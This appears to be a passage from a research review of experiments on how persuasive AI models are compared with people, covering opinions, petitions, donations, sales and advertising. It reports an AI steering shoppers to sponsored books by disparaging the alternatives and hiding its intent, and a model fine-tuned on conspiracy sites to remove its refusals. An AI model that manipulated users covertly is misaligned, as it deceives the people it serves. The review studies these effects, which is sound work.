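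That forecast is much less certain than the finding that returns diminish within the tested range. A power law, another curve with diminishing returns, predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points from the same kind of growth. To compare the curves, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others. The average error was 1.40 for the best-fitting curve, which has a limit, and 1.51 for the power law. Other measures of fit favour the curve with a limit more clearly, but the experiment tested only smaller models, where the two curves nearly coincide, and not the larger sizes where they diverge.

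#### Staying on topic

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, being on the right topic and arguing for the right side. This task completion score was the only feature that reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, size no longer made a significant difference.

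The smallest models may have failed simply because they wrote gibberish or went off topic. The two commercial models already had perfect scores on the three-point checklist, so further growth can't make them more persuasive by raising those scores. It is harder to tell whether growth could help in other ways, because the checklist can't distinguish a competent message from a brilliant one. The researchers also caution that the score may only be a proxy for qualities they didn't measure.

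Emotional language, moral language, readability and length did not predict persuasiveness. However, the researchers had asked every model for about 200 words, so length had little room to vary. The length result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that AI persuades by saying more, and it gives almost no indication of how persuasive messages five times as long would be.

None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human benchmark, a set of ten messages that had proved persuasive in earlier research. Only about 1,300 people read the human messages, so the study could have missed a small advantage for the best models.

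### Newer models and training for persuasion

The model-size experiment covers models from early 2024 and earlier, so it leaves out GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and everything released since. GPT-4o's static messages had a 6.1-point effect on British adults, close to the 5.77 points for an average-sized model in the American experiment. This doesn't suggest a large jump in persuasiveness, but the comparison is rough because the people and issues were different.

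The results also apply only to models not trained to persuade. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied what such training adds to the persuasiveness of static text. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused some requests to be more persuasive. They then trained a copy of this model on persuasive arguments as well. They gave a third version further training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

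The 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues, all from the same source, and gave their opinion before and after each text. The version with persuasion training shifted opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the version with conspiracy training alone. The further stage added almost nothing (0.03). GPT-4's personalised messages had no more effect than neutral texts. The average shift after reading the small persuasion-trained model's texts was more than three times as large as the shift after reading GPT-4's.

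If this holds up, a small model with the right training can write more persuasive messages than a far larger one without it, and the diminishing returns from model size don't limit what training can achieve. But the result for GPT-4 conflicts with the other experiments. With about 160 people per group, the study would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations more than half the time. A supplementary analysis that accounted for participants' initial opinions put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text, although their averages were nearly identical. The researchers did not preregister their plan. The advantage of persuasion training over conspiracy training is better supported, but it may not carry over to a model that never went through the conspiracy stage.

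### When people know that AI is involved

Most readers in these experiments did not know that an AI had written the message. In the assault weapons experiment by Bai and colleagues, 94 percent of people who read an AI message believed that a human had written it. The experiments therefore measured the effect of undisclosed AI text. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving towards mandatory labels for such text in politics, so campaigns may not be able to leave it undisclosed.

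Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, examined how people judge campaigns that use AI openly. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about a political issue they considered important. The study randomly varied whether the contact would be a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the purpose would be to inform or to persuade.

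In both countries, people thought the AI contact less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less. AI did not consistently reduce the sixth outcome, willingness to take part in the conversation. People also thought less of the outreach when it openly aimed to persuade, whether the conversation would be with a human or a chatbot, so their dislike of AI persuasion is partly a dislike of persuasion in general.

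Nobody in this experiment received a message or had a conversation, so the penalties don't show that a label makes a text less convincing. Someone can resent being approached by a chatbot and still find its argument good. People may also react less strongly to a labelled leaflet than to the prospect of talking to a machine. If the penalties carry over to real campaigns, they are more likely to reduce reach and repeated contact than to make each message less convincing, because people who avoid a campaign don't see its next message. That would matter most to a persuader who relies on contacting the same people repeatedly.

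### What follows if each message works equally well

When an AI message moves the average reader as much as a human one, the persuader gains only by producing messages more cheaply and in greater numbers. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could spread a single story through many articles that differ in style and wording, which would also make the campaign harder to detect. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation campaign, found that AI tools helped increase both the number of articles and the range of subjects. However, publishing more articles doesn't guarantee more readers.

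Being able to produce drafts easily could still raise the effect per contact if the persuader can tell which one is best. In the model-size experiment, the effect varied from message to message with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, while the differences between models that were not explained by size had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. If three drafts on the same issue varied as much as those messages and followed a bell curve, a persuader who always picked the best one would gain 2.9 points on average over one who picked at random. The logarithmic curve predicts about the same gain from a model ten times the size.

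It is hard to tell which draft will be most persuasive. In a study by Bai and colleagues, participants who chose among five AI messages improved the result by less than a point. Tailoring the text to its reader does not clearly help either. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between personalised and generic messages from GPT-4.

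Letting the reader reply could also make each contact more persuasive, but the results conflict. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but *The levers of political persuasion* found that conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages.

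## Does AI outdo skilled people by technique or by how much it says?

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. This suggests that the lead came more from how much the AI said than from its technique, though it is less clear what kind of quantity matters. The researchers point to the number of factual claims, but coached debaters matched the restricted AI while apparently making fewer than half as many.

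### The human competitors

The first three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, each stated with a drawback, such as admitting more immigrants despite the strain on public services. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns, each made up of a message from the participant and a reply. The AI partners were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

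The table shows the human side. Effects and leads are in percentage points, and each lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way.

| Persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
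| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 online workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which side of each issue would be easiest to argue, and the other groups then argued the same positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The selected laypeople and the debaters earned a bonus for each conversation in proportion to their effect relative to the AI's, with £15 for matching it.

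Skill matters among people, since the debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than random laypeople's. But the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they don't usually work by typing to strangers.

A group average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Because a single persuader's results are noisy, the statistical model pulls these estimates towards the group average, which may understate the best performers. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (the debaters who returned for coaching have two each) were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

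Tiredness doesn't explain the result either. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they didn't become less effective as they went on.

### Eight hours of coaching

In Study 2, the researchers gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued the same issues again.

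Coaching lengthened the debaters' messages by about ten words (19 percent) and added about 1.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation (a 54 percent increase). Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Some of the world's best debaters had the AI's instructions and replies in front of them and still did not catch up, which suggests that its lead did not come from a trick people can copy once they see it. However, eight hours may be too little time to learn a new way of arguing, and the interval does not rule out a gain of 2.5 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra practice, since no debaters returned without coaching for comparison. Even debaters who understand the AI's method can't type 300 words in a second.

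### An AI that writes at a debater's pace

The other part of Study 2 slowed the AI down. For some participants, the researchers aimed for 51-word replies that arrived after 92 seconds, close to the debaters' averages in Study 1. Software drew each delay from a bell curve with the extremes cut off, so the waits varied.

Length was harder to control, because some models kept writing more than the instructions asked for and others less. The researchers therefore changed each model's target every day, using its average so far and the share of the planned conversations already collected:

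**next target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)**

Suppose the debaters average 51 words per reply, and a model has averaged 60 after 40 percent of its conversations. The model's next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words in the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51. This matches the debaters' average length, though individual replies can still be longer or shorter.

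With limits on length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), so a small advantage for either side remains possible. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited version (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Both versions used the same models and persuasion strategy, and the limits were the only deliberate difference between them.

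The experiment can't show how much of those 4.2 points comes from longer replies and how much from faster ones, because the researchers changed both at once. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest or start doing something else. Participants enjoyed the slower conversations less, by 6.4 points, but continued them for almost as many turns, an average of 6.4 compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each. This suggests the loss of content mattered more than the wait, although bored participants may also rate the arguments lower.

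How much the AI writes probably doesn't explain all of its lead over less skilled people. The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, so its effect was also about 9.7 points, roughly twice that of the random laypeople and well above that of the canvassers. These groups took part in different experiments, and laypeople may have written less than debaters. Even so, an AI that writes at a debater's pace seems to argue about as well as a very good debater.

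Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *This House Debates AI*. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, in 100 six-turn written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner in 51.2 percent of the debates. They scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and convincingness. The model is older than those in the 2026 persuasion experiments, and the raters were judging debates between others rather than having someone try to change their own minds.

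### The case for factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes largely from how much information it delivers. They measured this by claim density, which their earlier work had linked to persuasion. An automated system extracted every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and searched the web to check it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12.

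Across 13 groups of people and versions of AI in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. That figure comes from a straight-line fit with claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. The fit was about as close among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. But there were only four human groups, and they also differed in talent, training and pay. A group of better persuaders could make more claims and also be more persuasive for other reasons.

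To test whether the AI had an advantage beyond the number of claims it made, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from the number of claims in the conversation and whether the partner was a person or an AI. If the AI had some additional skill, it should still come out ahead of people who made the same number of claims, but it didn't reliably do so. People were 0.9 points behind the AI when the restricted AI was left out (the interval runs from 3.0 behind to 1.1 ahead) and 1.4 points ahead when it was included (from 0.1 behind to 3.0 ahead).

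Few people can have made anywhere near 37 claims in a conversation, so the regression compares AI and human partners whose claim counts rarely overlap. Its result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Participants also influence how many claims they receive. Someone who is interested and open to persuasion may keep the conversation going longer and draw out more claims, which would link claims to persuasion even if the claims had no effect.

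The AI's lead over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This also fits the information account, because someone who has already heard the main facts learns less from a partner who lists them all.

The number of claims predicted persuasion less well when the researchers counted only accurate ones. If people changed their minds because they were learning true things about the issue, accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as all claims together. A participant in the middle of a chat usually can't tell a true statistic from a false one, so both may persuade. A stream of specific figures may also make the persuader seem knowledgeable, whatever the figures are.

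### The debaters matched the AI with fewer claims

The coaching results allow a rough test of whether AI persuades more because it makes more claims. If the 1.6 claims added by coaching were a 54 percent increase, the debaters made about 3.0 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12, more than two and a half times as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive than they were.

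How surprising this is depends on how much we should expect each claim to add to the persuasive effect. Going from 4.6 claims to the unrestricted AI's 37 takes almost exactly three doublings, and the gap in persuasive effect was 4.1 points. If the number of claims explained the whole gap, each doubling would add about 1.4 points. The table applies that rate to the three comparisons in Study 2.

| Comparison | Claims | Predicted difference | Observed difference (95% interval) |
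|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before and after coaching | 3.0 → 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Coached debaters and restricted AI | 4.6 → 12 | 1.9 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Restricted and unrestricted AI | 12 → 37 | 2.2 | 4.2 (2.8 to 5.5) |

The account accurately predicts the small gain from coaching but places the restricted AI about 2 points too high. The last two rows both reflect this discrepancy, so they don't count as separate failures. They also don't refute the account, because its predictions are uncertain too. The gap of 4.1 points could be as small as 2.5, in which case the account would predict a lead of only 1.2 points for the restricted AI, which is within the observed interval. The figure of 4.6 claims comes from the 40 debaters with fact-checked conversations in both experiments, so it may not be exact for the whole group.

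Still, the comparison suggests that a claim's effect depends on who makes it. Debaters may choose claims that answer the other person's objection, while an AI instructed to provide information may include whatever facts fit. If so, the debaters had better technique than the AI.

The coached debaters and the restricted AI, which tied, wrote about the same amount per conversation, but the AI made more claims. Multiplying average message length by the number of turns gives roughly 290 words per conversation for the debaters, 330 for the restricted AI and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. The first two totals are close even though Study 2 matched the length of messages, not of whole conversations, and the debaters' conversations were shorter at 4.7 turns. The restricted AI made about 3.7 claims per 100 words, compared with 1.6 for the debaters, which would have left it less room to explain why each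 fact mattered.

So the three conditions are consistent with the AI persuading more by saying more, whether it adds new facts, explanations or answers to objections. They don't establish this, because the unrestricted AI was also far quicker, and three averages can fit many explanations. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment that varied how warm an AI assistant's answers were and how far it tailored them to the user's context, found that answer length did not predict persuasion. But tailoring also made the answers longer, so the analysis could not separate the effect of length from that of tailoring.

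#### How to test claims directly

An experiment could settle much of this by randomising the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. Every reply could have 50 words and arrive after 90 seconds. A random half of the participants would get four claims in each reply, and the rest would get one claim with an explanation. If the four-claim group is persuaded more, the number of claims has an effect of its own. If both groups are persuaded equally, claim density is probably a sign of something else, such as longer replies or a better-informed persuader. If the one-claim group is persuaded more, the extra claims are taking space from something more useful.

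The words that replace the missing claims also persuade. The measured effect of the four claims could depend on whether the filler is an explanation, a story or a friendly remark, so the experiment would need more than one kind. Adding one group with longer replies at the same delay and another with the same short replies but no delay would separate the effect of length from that of speed.

Study 2 measured the difference between its two AI versions to within about 1.4 points. An experiment with similar precision would probably detect a 2-point effect of claims but usually miss a 1-point effect.

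The closest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion*, where Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the AI's instructions at random. Some instructions led to both more claims and more persuasion, and the random assignment means that differences between participants can't explain this. But an instruction to use facts may change the tone, structure and length of a reply as well as the number of claims in it.

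### Wording that conveys conviction

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) suggests that AI's advantage may come partly from sounding certain. In the main experiment, people answered ten quiz questions for a reward while a persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 7.6 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude.

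People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for a wrong one. Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0 percent or lowered it to 62.4 percent.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the people. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's advantage each of five features accounted for. The features were total words, emotional tone, and three types of wording, one of which was maximizers such as "absolutely" and "completely". When all five were in one model, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant share of the advantage.

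Maximizers accounted for only 1.4 points of an advantage that this analysis put at 7.9. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but its confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. The analysis measured the contribution of maximizers fairly precisely but could barely measure that of length, so it doesn't show that conviction matters more than quantity. Schoenegger and colleagues also caution that they only counted words, without considering how persuaders used them, and that maximizers may be a proxy for other features of AI writing.

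A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, fits neither explanation well. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude and wrote more than three times as much as the human persuaders, but it was not significantly more persuasive than they were overall. It did better only when arguing for wrong answers, which quiz takers accepted 34.7 percent of the time from DeepSeek and 28.2 percent of the time from people. The human results came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that neither length nor confident wording guarantees an advantage.

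A confident tone may also become less persuasive once people notice the speaker making false arguments. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because people grew less willing to accept its wrong answers. Human persuaders showed no such decline. After quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference, which suggests that Claude's gap doesn't arise only because sceptical people are more likely to see through false arguments.

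Hackenburg and colleagues later tested markers of conviction in their own conversations and found no evidence that these markers explained the AI's lead. The results may differ because a quiz question has a correct answer, so a partner who says "definitely" hints that they know it. Nobody can know in the same way whether Britain should keep the monarchy, so participants have less reason to treat a partner's certainty as information.

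### Beyond paid text chats

All of these comparisons took place in writing, which suits a system that can produce 300 words almost instantly. People speak much faster than they type, and a spoken AI can't usefully talk faster than its listener can follow. If the AI leads debaters because it produces more words in the same time, its lead should shrink in speech. A face-to-face persuader can also build rapport, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found only small gains from video over text in political messaging.

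The chat rules may also have held people back. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. By Study 2, the debaters had researched the issues for about 16 hours, but they had to type out every fact again. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could say much more. Letting debaters paste their own notes would test the throughput explanation, because they could say more without any change in who they are or what they know.

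The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor messaging a patient, or someone writing to a friend, starts with trust that neither a debater nor an AI had in these experiments. If that trust makes one well-chosen reason enough to persuade someone, making 37 claims may add little.

Finally, participants received about £12 an hour, whereas someone who gets an unsolicited message can ignore it, and may be more likely to if it is nearly 300 words long. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's lead over professionals probably does not carry over outside the laboratory. An advantage that depends on saying more is especially vulnerable, because it requires people to read the whole message.

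## Does technique matter more when the aim is action?

Concentrating on facts about the issue is one of the best strategies for changing opinions, but not for getting people to act. When researchers had AI systems campaign for real petitions, it brought in fewer signatures than any other strategy they compared. It still brought in many, and the gaps between strategies were modest.

### Signing a petition

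*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who gave 17,950 responses. Participants chatted with a commercial AI model for about seven minutes. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. In the other groups, the AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or in favour of protecting trees. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

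The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five people, in the second (March 2026). These are shares of people who acted, not shifts on an opinion scale. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of their study bonus, although the AI's task was to win a signature.

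The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy added to the share of people who signed.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Making a plan | Help the person settle when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
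| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact of acting | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence and expert findings on why the cause matters | 16.2 |

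Facts about the issue were the least effective strategy for getting people to sign the petition but among the best for raising support for it. The order of the other strategies is less certain. The gap between any two of them could be off by roughly 4 points either way, so the combined strategy may not be more effective than making a plan.

The first experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions picked at random from a pool of 200. But the two raised signing about equally, by 12 and 13 points respectively.

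### Why facts did less for action

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most collected the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither is significantly different from zero, but with so few groups to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. These correlations also compare groups, so a person who has just changed their mind could still be more likely to sign.

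Groups of participants that reported learning more also changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but they were no more likely to sign (correlations of −0.15 and −0.16).

One explanation is that the changes in opinion and the signatures come from different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on opinions were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among those who did. Suppose facts move opponents' support from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale. That raises the average opinion a good deal, but these people still won't sign. Supporters who start at 90 have little to learn or room to move, yet may sign if someone asks them to do it now. Political campaigns have long treated persuading the undecided and mobilising supporters as separate jobs.

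The instructions may also explain part of the gap. Every version of the AI was meant to win a signature, but the one that gave facts had to argue about the issue, while most of the others had to talk about taking action. Some of the difference could come from how often the AI brought the conversation back to the petition. The researchers also did not keep the replies the same length.

Even so, these results limit what we can conclude from AI's lead in changing opinions, which seemed to depend on how much it said. If the strategy that adds the most factual claims does no better, or somewhat worse, at getting people to act, then adding claims does not work for every persuasive aim. A persuader has to choose a technique that suits the aim, which supports the idea that choosing techniques better could increase persuasive power.

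However, the best strategy won only about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst, whereas the strongest effect on opinions was more than ten times the weakest (0.25 versus 0.02 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy may matter considerably more for opinions than for actions like these. The contrast is smaller in absolute terms. The best and worst strategies differed by 7.5 percentage points in signing, which is 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations if between a fifth and four fifths of participants signed. That is not far below the gap of 0.23 for opinions.

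The researchers took all eight strategies from existing work on persuasion. One of them, growing commitment, closely resembles foot-in-the-door. The combined strategy gave the AI the most freedom, but only to choose among techniques that people had already described.

### Raising money for a charity

In the last of their four experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional fundraising canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, the same British firm as in the opinion experiment, and had the same pay and prizes as in that experiment. The firm had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

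Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). This was partly because the share of people who donated was 6.0 points higher with the AI. Donors in the AI group also gave about 13 pence more than the canvassers' donors.

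This lead could come from better technique or from saying more, because the AI wrote at its normal length and speed. The researchers had held it to human limits only in the earlier experiment with debaters. The topic may also favour a persuader who can write more, because what a donation achieves is a question of fact.

Participants' ratings of their partners don't settle the question. Participants rated the AI higher on all seven ways in which a conversation might lead to a donation, the same seven as in the petition experiment. The largest gaps were for making a plan (15.0 points) and growing commitment (12.6). Impact, the one strategy the AI had instructions to use, came third (10.3). The AI may have used the other techniques unprompted, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

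Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, came closer to matching the amount of text by having both GPT-4.5 and human writers produce social media posts of at most 280 characters for six American cancer charities. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were students trained in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 participants, they were ordinary Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much money as possible. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The AI's posts raised slightly but significantly more money in both experiments.

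AI therefore seems to keep a small advantage when neither side can write at length, at least over writers who aren't professional fundraisers. But participants saw the AI and human posts side by side, and money given to one charity couldn't go to another. The result shows which posts attracted more of the money, not how much each would have raised alone.

### Choosing a book

An AI shopping assistant can influence which options people consider and how attractive each one looks. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways.

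| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| AI chat, AI tries to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI tries to persuade and to hide that it is doing so | 40.7% |

About 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Moving from a search engine to a chat made no significant difference, so the format alone doesn't explain the result. Instructing the AI to persuade raised the share who picked a sponsored book by 34.4 points over a neutral chat. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce that share.

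The AI systems promoted sponsored books partly by playing down the others. They praised nearly every sponsored book and spent an average of 67 more words describing it, while adding caveats to the alternatives or describing them flatly. These caveats and flat descriptions were the best predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book, better than tailoring the recommendation to the reader. Praise did not predict the choice, but the AI praised sponsored books so consistently that there was little variation to measure. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so participants who were easy to steer may also have prompted the AI to use more of them.

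Talking down a rival product is a common sales technique. The experiment had no human sellers, so it can't show whether the AI did this better than a person would. It does suggest that the balance of text can matter as well as the total, since an adviser can describe all the options and still favour one by saying less about the rest.

The choice was also easier to influence than most purchases. Participants expected to receive the book free, and could take $1 instead. Between 61 and 70 percent of each group preferred the dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. People whom the AI had steered kept their book about as often as anyone else, which Salvi and colleagues see as a sign of real conviction. But most participants valued their book at less than a dollar, and people are probably easier to steer between options they care little about.

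### Advertising and sales outside the laboratory

Field experiments avoid the problem of paid attention, because customers can ignore whatever they see. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven that a large international online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the company at the time and a third was its employee. These are the four experiments in which AI wrote something that might persuade a customer and the researchers had detailed sales data:

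| What the AI wrote | Sample | Control group | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions before a purchase | 44,614 customers | A message that no service was available | +16.3% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Push messages on phones | 13.7 million customers | Human-written messages | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles of Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

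The largest gain came where customers would otherwise have had no one to answer them. In another comparison, the chatbot and human agents gave similar results. The product descriptions also filled a gap, since nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no text. Sales did not rise significantly where AI wording replaced human wording. The gains seem to come more from providing information at all than from a better technique, though Fang and colleagues could not separate informing customers from persuading them.

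The push messages did slightly increase the number of buyers. The AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages and the staff wrote about 2,000, and the share of customers who bought something rose by 3 percent. Because so few people buy after a push message, that was about one extra buyer for every 21,000 customers in the AI group. Only about 40 percent of that group received AI messages, so the effect of receiving one may have been larger.

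*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a field test on the social network X in which advertisements by teams of one person and one AI did about as well as those by teams of two people. The test covered 4.9 million views but only 7,546 clicks, so it could have missed a difference of a few percent.

Training on customers' responses seems to help. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta built to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta's researchers collected past advertisements with the same image but different wording, and trained a reward model to predict which wording would get more clicks. They then trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to write text that the reward model scored highly. They also penalised long texts, because the model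 otherwise tended to write too much.

In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Over ten weeks, about 3.3 percent of views led to a click for advertisers with AdLlama, compared with about 3.1 percent for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 percent. The comparison was with another AI, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people.

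Better wording may not account for the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their text, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so it had more to choose from. The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks, which don't always lead to purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

Researchers were already widely using reinforcement learning to optimise advertisements for clicks and similar measures before AdLlama, according to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023). AdLlama's training data also came from advertisements that people had written and tested, so it mainly learned which existing kinds of wording work.

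### When acting costs more

Most of these acts took moments and cost almost nothing. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from money they had just received, while donors who gave to Save the Children through AppcoUK contributed an average of about £36 each. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect when they offered participants a new bonus months later.

The first petition experiment also included a more tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. The AI conversations added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Clicks and signatures are too different to compare directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that can get people to sign a petition can also get them to do something that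 takes much more time, such as giving up an evening.

The best technique could change again for more demanding acts. Making a plan is meant to help people carry out an intention later, when they are busy or have forgotten about it. In the petition experiments, people could sign immediately after the conversation, so they had little need for a plan. Planning might have a larger advantage for voting next month or giving every month, because people make those decisions long after the conversation ends.

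## Has AI found persuasive methods that people do not use?

No experiment discussed here shows AI using a persuasive method that people do not. The most likely candidates are familiar techniques that AI uses at a higher rate than people do, or better ways of choosing among them. However, most of the experiments could not have detected a method that nobody had already described.

### Fitting the message to the person

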